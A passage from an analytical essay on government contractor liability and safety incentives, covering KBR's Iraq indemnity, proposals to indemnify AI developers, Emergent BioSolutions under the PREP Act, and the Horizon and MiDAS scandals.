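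The Army argued that it never intended to cover KBR's own misconduct, and pointed to the Oregon jury's findings. Judge Delman ruled for KBR in *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc* in August 2015. He reasoned that the exclusion did not mention outsiders' claims, so KBR could recover its costs even if it had behaved badly. In its second-quarter 2016 report, KBR (2016) announced a settlement in which the government reimbursed $33 million of legal fees plus interest and agreed to cover future fees or adverse decisions in the litigation.

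No soldier collected anything from the Oregon verdict, and the government paid KBR's lawyers for fighting the soldiers' claims. Project On Government Oversight's *Army Ordered to Pay KBR's Legal Expenses* reported that some of them billed up to $750 an hour. Paying for a contractor's defense lowers q, the chance that a victim can sue and prove the case, because the contractor can keep fighting with little concern for cost. The clause gave the Army the right to direct the defense or push for a settlement, but the Army chose not to use that right.

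Of the $81 million judgment, $75 million was punitive damages, which cannot punish a company if the government reimburses it. The Army might still have resisted paying them, because the clause requires the head of the agency to find any payment "just and reasonable".

### What an ordinary contract reimburses

KBR's indemnity was unusual, but under its Iraq contract the government also paid KBR's allowable costs plus a fee. Cost-reimbursement contracts like this one give a supplier much of the same protection even without an indemnity.

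The federal procurement rules include a standard insurance clause for these contracts. Under this clause, the government reimburses the cost of insurance that it requires or approves. It also covers liability for death, injury or property damage that insurance does not cover, even if the contractor was negligent. The government must pay only what available appropriations allow. The clause excludes liability resulting from willful misconduct or bad faith by senior managers, and this exclusion does apply to outsiders' claims. A company that deliberately hid a danger could therefore be worse off under the routine clause than under the wartime indemnity.

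The government generally reimburses contractors for reasonable legal costs, but when it or a whistleblower accuses a contractor of fraud, the contractor recovers none of those costs if it loses and can recover up to 80 percent if it wins. In *U.S. Government Matters*, a note to its accounts for September 2017, KBR wrote that it could bill the government for legal costs and any damages in more than 60 lawsuits over burn pits in Iraq and Afghanistan. It based this on its logistics contract with the Army and did not mention a special indemnity.

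### What reimbursement does to the incentive

In the earlier example, a $10 million precaution prevents $20 million of expected harm a year. In the table, victims have an 80 percent chance of proving their case against the developer (q = 0.8) and then an 80 percent chance of overcoming its legal defenses (d = 0.8).

| Share of the bill the government reimburses (r) | s | Saving the developer sees | Buys the precaution? |
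|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | $12.8 million | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | $6.4 million | No |
| 1 | 0 | $0 | No |

The developer stops buying the precaution once the government covers more than about 22 percent of the bill. With full reimbursement, changes elsewhere in tort law make no difference. For example, a ruling that weakens contractors' defenses raises d, but s stays at zero.

The table assumes that the developer pays for the precaution, but under a cost-reimbursement contract the government may pay for that too. A fully covered developer then gains nothing directly from preventing the accident and loses nothing by paying for safety, so its fee becomes its main financial incentive. Livermore's contract for 1999 let the Energy Department deduct at most $252,000 for poor safety and health performance. If stopping work for repairs would cost a contractor with such terms $2 million in missed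 performance bonuses, it would lose less money by continuing to work.

This also lets officials simply order the precaution and pay for it, which they cannot do with a private supplier. But they have to know that it is needed, and the contractor is usually in a better position to find out.

### When an indemnity is worth giving

Governments have good reasons to offer indemnities. KBR argued that no private company could bear the "catastrophic financial exposure" of the work in Iraq. Nobody can check whether KBR would have refused the contract without an indemnity, since any bidder would want one either way. But insurance against unknown chemicals in a war zone would have been hard to buy in two weeks.

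An indemnity can also protect victims if the defendant goes bankrupt, as 3M's wealth protected the service members who sued over Aearo's earplugs. The Rocky Flats landowners also had a solvent payer, but they waited 26 years for a settlement.

The cost may also give the agency a reason to supervise its contractor. Federal law generally requires an agency that loses a contract dispute to repay the Treasury, whereas FTCA awards seldom come out of the agency's budget. This incentive works poorly when payment comes due long after the responsible officials have left. KBR received its settlement 13 years after the Army approved the indemnity.

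A deductible preserves some of the contractor's incentive to take precautions. If the developer in the table had to pay the first $100 million of any judgment, the precaution would save it $640,000 a year. That would justify a $500,000 test but not the $10 million precaution, which would require a deductible of almost $1.6 billion. Few suppliers could pay that much, so the government would again be relying on a firm that might go bankrupt.

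An exclusion for willful misconduct targets the worst behavior without exposing the contractor to liability for every accident. It would be better for the government to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the contractor, because otherwise the victims could be left suing a contractor that can't pay. An exclusion based on what senior managers knew can encourage them not to ask, so it should also cover deliberate decisions to avoid testing.

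Putting the fee at risk avoids some of these problems, since the government can withhold money it has not yet paid. In March 1999 the Energy Secretary directed that a contractor's entire fee depend on safety. At Savannah River, that would have put $61.5 million at risk, hundreds of times the fine Westinghouse had received. But this works only if officials are willing to withhold the fee. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, radioactive tritium leaked into an aquifer that supplied nearby residents' drinking water. The Energy Department had consistently rated the contractor's safety performance good or excellent, though it eventually ended the contract.

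### Indemnities and prices after *Hencely*

After the Supreme Court let Winston Hencely's suit over the Bagram bombing proceed, contractors' lawyers looked for other ways to shift the risk. David Panzer, who represents government contractors, told Bloomberg Law that companies might push for indemnities in contract negotiations. Without protection from insurance, statutory immunity or an indemnity, he said, they would have "no choice" but to raise their prices. The law firm Bracewell (2026) also noted that contractors might build the cost of liability into future contracts or insurance policies.

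These responses affect safety very differently. A higher fixed price leaves the contractor with a reason to prevent accidents, but a full indemnity does not. Insurance falls in between, because an insurer can charge a careless contractor more. That incentive weakens if the contractor can bill the premium to the government.

For victims, though, an indemnity is better than a written order authorizing the dangerous conduct. Both can remove the contractor's incentive to be careful, but the order may also defeat the victim's claim. If the Army wants to keep the price down without leaving victims unpaid, it could cover losses above the contractor's insurance and refuse to reimburse a meaningful part of the losses below it.

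### Copying the nuclear scheme for AI

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers to cover, and charge them for the risk in advance. Every developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

Trout criticizes how the government priced its indemnities for commercial nuclear power plants. The government multiplied a plant's maximum output by a fixed rate, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely. A fee based on the actual risk would restore that incentive. In the earlier example, a developer with a 2 percent annual chance of causing a $2 billion accident would pay $40 million a year. The $10 million precaution would reduce that fee to $20 million, so the developer would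 buy it even though the government covered the whole accident.

The fee must depend on what the developer does. If the government noticed less than half of the reduction in risk, the fee would fall by less than $10 million and the developer would save money by skipping the precaution. An official could inspect the developer but would probably know less about its systems than the developer does.

Trout would instead survey independent experts and the developers themselves, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent estimates the risk and predicts how others will answer. Respondents earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents predict on average that 10 percent of the group will call a risk high, but 25 percent do, those who called it high receive a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others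 think, so they can usually expect their honest answer to have the best chance of being surprisingly common, provided most other people are honest too.

Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's estimate when setting that developer's fee, making sure that independent experts outnumber developers, and fining companies that coordinate their answers. These rules could lead to more honest answers, but the experts could still be wrong, and there are no records of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

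The proposal also risks repeating the problem with nuclear fees. Trout recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers that used the same amount could take very different precautions. Trout envisages individual fees, but the experts would need detailed information about each company's safeguards to set them well. A threshold based on computing power would also miss many military systems, because a company could train a dangerous drone targeting system with far less computation than a leading language model requires.

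Private insurers offer another way to price the risk. Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favors requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer they own jointly. Each would then have a reason to monitor the others, since one company's disaster would cost them all. Trout would not accept an insurer owned by a single developer, because that developer would still bear the risk. The article says insurance reduces accidents only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. Insurers can inspect policyholders, charge deductibles and refuse to cover firms that ignore safety standards.

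Trout notes that no government could pay for a disaster that destroyed civilization, so the fees would have to be used to prevent one. Trout would spend part of them on safety research, adding public money to projects that several developers supported. The program should also expire on a set date or shift more of the risk to developers over time, so that it does not outlast the need for it.

If a developer that sells mainly to the state works under cost-reimbursement contracts and can bill its indemnity fee to the government, a safer design lowers the government's costs but not the developer's. In the example, the agency would keep the $20 million reduction in the fee, and the developer would have no more reason to take the precaution than under a free indemnity. To preserve the incentive, the government would have to make the fee nonreimbursable, or agree on a fixed price in advance and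 let the developer keep what it saves.

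## Emergent BioSolutions, a vaccine maker that lived on public contracts

Emergent BioSolutions, an American vaccine maker, has had both an indemnity, which changes who pays the victim, and a statutory immunity, which takes away the victim's claim. For more than two decades it was also the only company licensed to supply the United States with anthrax vaccine, so the government could not easily switch suppliers.

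### The only licensed anthrax vaccine

In 1998 Michigan sold its public vaccine plant in Lansing to a new company, BioPort, for about $25 million. The plant made the country's only licensed anthrax vaccine, and its main customer was the Defense Department, which had just decided to vaccinate the entire armed forces. But the plant had closed for renovation, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve the new production line until January 2002. BioPort ran short of money within a year of the sale. In 1999 the Defense Department used Public Law 85-804, which also authorized KBR's indemnity, to advance the company money and more than double the price per dose.

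The Army had already used the same law to indemnify the plant, partly because vaccinating so many people might reveal unforeseen reactions. Service members who blamed the vaccine for their illnesses sued BioPort. In 2006 a federal court in Michigan ruled for the company in several of these cases, relying on the government contractor defense and on a Michigan law that protects makers of FDA-approved drugs.

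BioPort had by then become Emergent BioSolutions. When it went public in 2006, nearly all its revenue came from the US government. That proportion fell as Emergent bought other businesses, including the maker of Narcan, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, but the government remained its largest customer. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, the government had spent nearly half the national emergency stockpile's budget on Emergent's anthrax vaccines.

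The government tried to find a second supplier. In 2004 it awarded VaxGen an $877.5 million contract to develop and supply a newer anthrax vaccine, but canceled it two years later when VaxGen missed a deadline. Emergent bought VaxGen's vaccine candidate in 2008.

### How the PREP Act works

In December 2005 Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, which protects the makers of emergency medical products. The protection begins when the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares that a disease or other threat is a public health emergency or might credibly become one. The declaration names the "covered countermeasures", such as vaccines, drugs and tests, and sets how long the protection lasts. No court can review the declaration.

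A declaration can come before the emergency starts. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation* dates the first declaration to January 2007, for a bird flu vaccine, and lists later ones for anthrax and smallpox. The COVID-19 declaration came in March 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, it protects every activity from development to use, if the activity relates to a federal contract or to a public health response that a government has authorized.

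Manufacturers, distributors, health workers and the officials who plan a vaccination program then become immune from nearly all claims for losses the product causes. The immunity covers design defects, manufacturing defects and failures to warn. Unlike under *Boyle*, a company does not have to show that officials approved the feature that caused the injury.

The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, this means the company acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. A victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not", and must sue in a single federal court in Washington, D.C.

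A court also cannot treat a manufacturer's FDA-regulated conduct as willful misconduct unless the government has brought an enforcement action that ended in a sanction, such as a fine or a criminal conviction. When the government is also the product's buyer, it can block a victim's lawsuit against its supplier by not bringing an enforcement action.

Most injured people can turn only to a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. It covers medical costs that nobody else has paid, some lost income and death benefits, but not pain and suffering. They generally must apply within one year of receiving the product.

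The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs the fund. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), people had filed 14,760 claims by June 1, 2026. The fund had decided 8,004 of them and paid 90. It had found another 59 eligible but either had not yet set a benefit or had found no expenses it could cover. The pace has improved since June 2024, when the fund had decided only a quarter of the claims received, according to GAO's *COVID-19*.

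The fund refused about 98 percent of the claims it decided, but nearly three-quarters of those refusals were for late applications or missing medical records, not because it judged the injury unrelated to the product. Among the claims it decided on the evidence of injury, about 8 percent succeeded. Awards can be tiny because the fund pays only what other sources do not. HRSA (2025) lists one of $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, though some other awards were far larger.

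Larger awards would help victims but wouldn't make manufacturers more careful, because taxpayers finance the fund. In cases of ordinary carelessness, the PREP Act reduces d, the chance that a claim survives every defense, to zero.

### The warnings at Bayview

Emergent's Bayview plant in Baltimore was partly a public project. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) awarded the company a $163 million contract to prepare for making vaccines in a pandemic. On May 24, 2020, the Trump administration awarded it another $628 million to support production of COVID-19 vaccines. Emergent also signed contracts to make vaccines for Johnson & Johnson ($482 million) and AstraZeneca ($174 million).

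Officials already knew the plant had serious problems. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a House staff report prepared for two Democratic committee chairs, describes two federal reviews from April 2020. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds emergency medicines, found that Bayview's quality systems were failing. FDA inspectors found that workers lacked training and that the plant did not adequately separate areas to prevent contamination. In June the FDA told Emergent it was not ready for commercial production.

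When a colleague asked Sean Kirk, Emergent's head of manufacturing, whether the quality group had room to improve, he replied privately that this was "a huge understatement". But in July he assured AstraZeneca that the company was confident in Bayview's quality systems. A second BARDA audit that summer found three critical problems, including poor control of microbes, but the administration added $30 million to the contract.

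That autumn, microbes spoiled seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine. AstraZeneca blamed poor cleaning, among other things, and sent its own staff to help. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson tested a batch of its own vaccine, about 15 million doses, and found that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated it. Emergent's workers had not decontaminated properly or disposed of waste safely. McKnight's Senior Living, citing the New York Times, reported that no contaminated doses reached the public.

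Emergent had also concealed possible problems from the FDA. In February 2021, about an hour before inspectors began a tour, employees removed "hold" tags, which marked a potential quality problem, from two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. They put the tags back that evening. A consultant working for Emergent concluded that employees did this "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers.

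The House report put the loss at nearly 400 million doses. Three months later, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the total to 525 million, after Johnson & Johnson rejected another 135 million doses made after Emergent restarted the plant. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World, Emergent disputed the original figure because unfinished batches are hard to convert into doses. The total also includes 60 million doses that expired in quarantine. Even without those, and allowing for a large conversion error, the waste was very large.

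### What the failure cost Emergent

Regulators, customers and investors all responded, but no vaccine recipient could have done so through an ordinary negligence suit.

| Who acted | What they did | What it meant for Emergent |
|---|---|---|
| FDA and HHS | Stopped AstraZeneca production for good and Johnson & Johnson production for several months | An idle plant |
| HHS | Stopped paying in April 2021 and ended the contract that November | Lost more than $320 million in future payments but kept $330 million |
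| Johnson & Johnson | Moved to end its contract in 2022 | Lost a major customer, but received $50 million in a 2024 settlement |
| Shareholders | Sued over the company's statements about its manufacturing | A $40 million settlement |
| Investors | Sold the shares | A fall from above $130 in August 2020 to about $2 in late 2023 |

The collapse in the share price was by far the largest penalty, although heavy debt and weaker sales elsewhere contributed to it. The collapse came too late to influence decisions in 2020, when the shares were rising. Senior executives received millions of dollars in raises and bonuses while vaccines were going to waste. The shareholder suit punished the company for misleading investors, so the company could have avoided it by admitting that its plant was unsafe, even if it never cleaned the plant.

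HHS could have tried to end the contract for default, on the grounds that Emergent had failed to perform. Instead, HHS and Emergent agreed to end it for the government's convenience, which an agency can do without proving fault. BARDA's director told House staff that this avoided a long and costly legal battle. HHS did not ask for the $330 million back, because the FDA had released some of the vaccine.

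Tort law added no discipline, and the PREP Act's immunity was only part of the reason. The contaminated doses injured nobody because they never left the manufacturing system. People who waited longer for a vaccine may have suffered, but none of them could have shown that a particular ruined batch would have prevented their illness. Even without immunity, the chance that a victim could sue and prove the case (q) would have been close to zero.

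If a contaminated dose had injured someone, Emergent could not have argued, under *Boyle* or *Yearsley*, that the government had ordered it to run a dirty plant, because its contract required good manufacturing practice. The PREP Act would still have blocked a negligence suit. The hidden tags would have helped the victim prove a wrongful purpose, but the victim would also have had to prove that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit of a vaccine in the middle of a pandemic.

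The declaration also protected Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, so they had less reason to worry that an injured patient would sue them over Emergent's mistakes. They still had reputations and money at stake. AstraZeneca paid Emergent more than $21 million for batches that failed or that Emergent abandoned. Both companies sent staff to the plant, but both went ahead with production after their own audits found serious faults.

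### Prizes that the government must be able to take away

Defense economists have described a form of discipline that does not depend on lawsuits. In *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, Rogerson (1989) argues that governments need to let suppliers earn unusually high profits on production contracts as "prizes" for developing something good. Rogerson used stock-market data to estimate the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found that they were large.

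In *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition*, Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2013) explain how a supplier collects the prize. It agrees on a fixed price for one batch of aircraft, finds cheaper ways to build them, and keeps the savings. The government learns the true cost only after it has negotiated the next contract or two. Because the prize arrives one batch at a time, the supplier has a reason to keep performing well. But the incentive is only as strong as the government's ability to put the remaining profits at risk, for instance by ending the program or bringing in a second producer.

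Early contracts can weaken that ability. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* examines stock-market reactions to all federal research and development contracts awarded to publicly traded US firms from 1984 through 2015. The average contract was worth 19 times its maximum revenue to the winning firm, though a small minority of firms won the most valuable contracts. The study attributes the extra value to an implicit promise that the government will later buy from the winner without competition.

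The same logic applies to the developer in the earlier example, which can spend $10 million a year to cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Suppose liability no longer affects it, but it expects future government work to bring profits worth $1.5 billion today. If it would certainly lose that work after an accident, the precaution reduces its expected losses by $15 million a year, so it takes the precaution. If the government depends on the developer so heavily that it would leave after only one accident in ten, the reduction is $1.5 million a year, and the developer doesn't take the precaution.

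Keeping a second supplier ready might raise the chance of losing the work to 70 percent. The precaution would then save $10.5 million, just enough to justify its $10 million cost. Because it prevents $20 million of expected harm, its net benefit is $10 million, so the government could spend up to that much a year on the second supplier for safety alone. A state-dependent developer has more to lose from the threat of losing the work than a firm with many private customers, provided the government can carry it out.

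Emergent's experience fits this account. The government could end the COVID-19 contract because Pfizer and Moderna were supplying vaccines. But it had no other licensed source of anthrax vaccine, and in January 2024 the Defense Department awarded Emergent a new contract worth up to $235.8 million to supply it.

The threat also depends on whether information reaches the officials who could act on it. *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (Rogerson, 1994) treats incentives inside government as a problem alongside those of suppliers. Robert Kadlec, the senior HHS official for emergency preparedness in 2020, told House investigators that nobody had informed him of the April inspections before BARDA awarded the contract.

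### Do important contractors suffer less?

Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, tested whether the government goes easier on the contractors it needs most. They measured the "abnormal return" on companies' shares when the press reported investigations, indictments and suspensions. The abnormal return is the part of a share's rise or fall that movements in the wider market do not explain. If a share falls 5 percent on a day when investors would have expected a 1 percent fall given the market's movement, the abnormal return is minus 4 percent.

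*Fraud in the DoD*, a 2019 thesis by the Air Force investigators McLaughlin and Rowe, reports that Karpoff and colleagues' sample contained 249 cases of alleged fraud at 98 companies from 1983 to 1995. Companies outside the 100 largest defense contractors lost market value and then government revenue, while those in the top 100 saw negligible changes in both. The gap in share returns between the two groups remained after Karpoff and colleagues controlled for company size, the type of fraud and previous offenses.

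This is good evidence that influence protects contractors, but it concerns fraud rather than dangerous products. A place in the top 100 is also only a rough measure of how hard a company is to replace. Among the smaller contractors, losses were related to how much of their revenue came from the government. A company that relies on government revenue can therefore be exposed if the government does not need that company.

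The more recent *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) similarly found that agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with firms accused by whistleblowers. Some of the allegations may have been false, in which case the agencies were right not to react.

McLaughlin and Rowe collected 511 fraud cases involving 96 defense contractors, with $13.5 billion in penalties, and found little or no relationship between penalties and later fraud. This does not prove that penalties fail to deter fraud, since companies prone to fraud are likely to have both more penalties and more later cases. The penalties were also small. The ten largest contractors paid about $7.4 billion over 24 years, less than 5 percent of the value of the contracts they received in fiscal 2018 alone.

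### Suspension and debarment

The government can also refuse to give a company new contracts by suspending or debarring it. A suspension requires "adequate evidence" of misconduct and usually lasts up to a year while an investigation or court case is under way. A debarment generally lasts up to three years and often follows a conviction. Neither automatically ends existing contracts, and an agency can still award new ones for compelling reasons. Under federal rules, both are meant to protect the government rather than to punish, so a company that replaces the responsible managers and improves its controls can often avoid them.

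Agencies have rarely used these powers against their largest suppliers. *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, examined the 43 companies that received the most federal contract money in fiscal 1999. Sixteen had criminal convictions, but the government had suspended or debarred only one.

Even when agencies suspend or bar a contractor, the effect can be slight. In 1989 the government barred Boeing's Washington office from contracting after the office mishandled Pentagon planning documents, but McLaughlin and Rowe point out that the office did not sell the government anything. Also in the 1980s, General Dynamics received $892.2 million in new contracts on the day its suspension ended.

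Debarring a sole supplier also hurts the customer. If the government had debarred Emergent, it would have had to make an exception for anthrax vaccine or wait years for another company to build a plant and win FDA approval. Emergent's managers could see this too, so they had little reason to fear debarment.

A government can prepare for this problem by paying for a second producer or by buying the right to give the first supplier's design and manufacturing records to another company. Both cost money even in years when the first supplier performs well, so they are easy to cut from a budget. A second supplier may also fail, as happened with the VaxGen contract.

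### Would the vaccine exist without immunity?

The obvious defense of the PREP Act is that without it, companies would not make emergency vaccines and more people would die. This concern has a precedent. In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu that scientists feared was related to the 1918 pandemic strain. President Ford proposed vaccinating every American, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who then refused to supply the vaccine without protection from liability.

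Their fears were reasonable. Two years earlier, in *Reyes v. Wyeth*, a federal appeals court had held a manufacturer liable for failing to warn a family about the risks of its polio vaccine, even though a nurse at a public clinic had given the dose. In a program for more than 200 million people, many would fall ill by coincidence after vaccination, and a company would have to pay lawyers even in the cases it won.

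In August 1976 Congress made the federal government the defendant in place of the manufacturers. Injured people had to bring their claims under the FTCA, but they could use any theory of liability available under state law, including strict liability. The government could recover what it paid from any manufacturer that had been negligent.

Vaccinations began in October. In December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials stopped the vaccinations because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The pandemic never came. More than 4,000 people filed claims, and the government eventually paid about $90 million.

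The swine flu program supports the claim that manufacturers sometimes need protection, but it does not show that victims must lose their right to sue. The 1976 law got the vaccine delivered and still gave injured people a defendant that could pay. Emergent sold anthrax vaccine under an Army indemnity before the PREP Act existed.

Immunity for unforeseeable side effects also differs from immunity for contamination that a company could have prevented. No manufacturer in 1976 could have known how many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome to expect, but Emergent could have trained its workers and cleaned its plant. Congress could keep the immunity for correctly made vaccines and remove it for contaminated ones. Manufacturers would object that lawyers would then blame contamination for every side effect, and that defending such claims is expensive. Requiring evidence from the batch's test records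 before a suit could proceed would screen out many of these claims.

A second option is to return to the 1976 arrangement, in which the government pays the victim and then recovers the money from the manufacturer if it was careless. This would spare companies most of the cost of defending weak claims and still give them a reason to be careful. But officials would have to sue a supplier they might still need, and in 2021 HHS chose to avoid a legal battle with Emergent even after its Bayview plant had ruined millions of doses.

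## Horizon in Britain and MiDAS in Michigan, where the victims' claims fell on the agency

The PREP Act bars most injured people from suing a vaccine maker. People could still sue when public bodies wrongly accused them of dishonesty based on two computer systems, Horizon in Britain and MiDAS in Michigan. Many eventually received money, almost all of it from those public bodies. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had contributed nothing by March 2026, and two vendors that worked on MiDAS settled for $180,000.

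### Money that was missing only in the software

The UK government owns the Post Office, but self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches under contract. In 1999 the Post Office began replacing their paper accounts with the Horizon computer system. Fujitsu had gained the contract the year before when it took over the British firm ICL, according to Computer Weekly, the trade magazine that first exposed the scandal. Staff entered each sale on a touchscreen, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

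Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In 2015 the operator of a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed to freeze, so the operator pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, and reported £24,000 missing.

Subpostmasters who suspected the software was at fault had little chance of proving it. In England and Wales the Post Office brought its own prosecutions, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that Fujitsu controlled technical evidence on which the cases depended, although it prosecuted nobody itself.

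The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It estimated that about 1,000 people were prosecuted, of whom only 50 to 60 were not convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Williams found that managers at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew Horizon was flawed and "maintained a fiction" that its data were accurate.

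A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

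### Who has paid for Horizon

The Post Office settled the group's claims for £57.75 million a few days before the 2019 judgment. Lawyers and the investors who had financed the case took most of the money, leaving the subpostmasters about £20,000 each. The Post Office and the government then set up several compensation schemes (Hyde, 2026, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*). These had paid more than £1.7 billion and settled 87 percent of claims by late October 2026, according to Lloyd (2026, *Post Office scandal*).

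The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report* (2025) quotes the inquiry's recommendation that claimants receive sums equivalent to those they would win in civil litigation. The £1.7 billion is therefore a rough estimate of the damages that tort law would have imposed if victims could have sued easily. It may be too low, because the Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, found that one of the main schemes was still offering claimants less than their claims were worth.

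According to the same report, the scandal had cost £2 billion and Fujitsu had contributed nothing to redress. In evidence published by the House of Commons, Fujitsu's Paul Patterson agreed that there were "absolutely problems in the system" and repeated the company's commitment to contribute. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Fujitsu had set aside "literally zero" in its accounts. Byrne had earlier told Computer Weekly that negotiations should start from an equal split, which would make Fujitsu's share of the compensation paid so far about £850 million.

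In June 2026 the committee urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. According to a November 11 headline listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, "last orders" for Fujitsu's contribution were coming "very soon". At the end of November, police said their criminal investigation was focusing on 15 suspects.

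One former subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, has sued Fujitsu directly. He ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, and went bankrupt after a court in 2007 ordered him to repay a supposed shortfall and pay £321,000 of the Post Office's legal costs. He is seeking millions of pounds from Fujitsu and the Post Office, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*. His case could test how far a British court will hold a software supplier responsible for how its government customer used the software's output.

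### Fujitsu's contracts since the scandal

In January 2024, soon after a television drama made the scandal a national issue, Fujitsu said it would pause bidding for new public contracts. Its staff treated the pause as "an extra gateway" rather than a ban, according to leaked documents seen by Computer Weekly, and a flow diagram showed them how to bid through partner companies. Existing customers could still extend their contracts. The tax authority extended one worth almost £60 million, and in December 2024 the Post Office extended Horizon for a year for £40 million, Computer Weekly reported. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu's roots in government go too deep* counted £450 million of government contracts in one 12-month period.

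The Post Office depended on Fujitsu, much as the Defense Department depended on Emergent for anthrax vaccine, and could not leave. It had to modify the Horizon contract because the replacement system was late, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website. The modification also allowed for an estimated £21 million of upgrades to Horizon's aging technology, so Fujitsu stood to earn money because its own system was old. In June 2026 the Post Office had still not signed part of the contract to replace Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026). In November the Mirror reported that Fujitsu was in line for another £24.8 million of public money.

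Computer Weekly's preview of 2026 reported that Fujitsu was losing some government business because of public anger over the scandal, and that private companies worried about their own reputations were avoiding the firm.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. Until August 2015, the software decided many fraud cases without human review. According to the federal appeals court's 2023 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published on FindLaw, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to each person whose claim it flagged, and certain answers or a failure to reply led automatically to a finding of fraud. Many of these people had stopped collecting benefits long before and had no reason to expect a message.

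MiDAS also used a method called income spreading, which could make an honest claim look false. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and collects benefits for the other eight. Income spreading averages the pay to $500 a week over the whole quarter, so the worker appears to have been earning during all eight weeks on benefits.

A worker found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, and Michigan law allowed an additional penalty of up to four times that amount. Someone accused of taking $3,000 could therefore owe $15,000. The plaintiffs in the Sixth Circuit case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) alleged that the agency garnished wages and seized tax refunds, and that most people learned of the accusation only after the time to appeal had run out. A later review of about 22,000 of the automated findings concluded that 93 percent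 did not involve fraud.

### Bauserman and the claim against Michigan

In 2015 Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency for violating their rights under Michigan's constitution. The case took almost nine years and went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court excluded claimants who first lost money before March 9, 2015, because they had missed a deadline for claims against the state. In July 2022 it held that the remaining claimants could seek damages.

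That October, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million, which lawmakers set aside in a spending bill, according to CBS News' *Michigan to pay $20M to people wrongly accused of fraud*. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. The agency had first estimated that MiDAS affected as many as 40,000 people, but MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that only 8,205 were eligible for the settlement and 3,206 filed claims. Each person who filed received more than the agency had taken from them. Because of the deadline and the low rate of claims, the number of people who shared in the settlement was about 8 percent of the agency's first estimate.

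Bauserman did not name the vendors as defendants. Bridge Michigan (2024) put the cost of MiDAS at $52 million, more than twice the settlement, and mentioned no attempt by Michigan to recover money from the vendors. No such attempt appears to have become public since.

### Cahoo and the claim against the vendors

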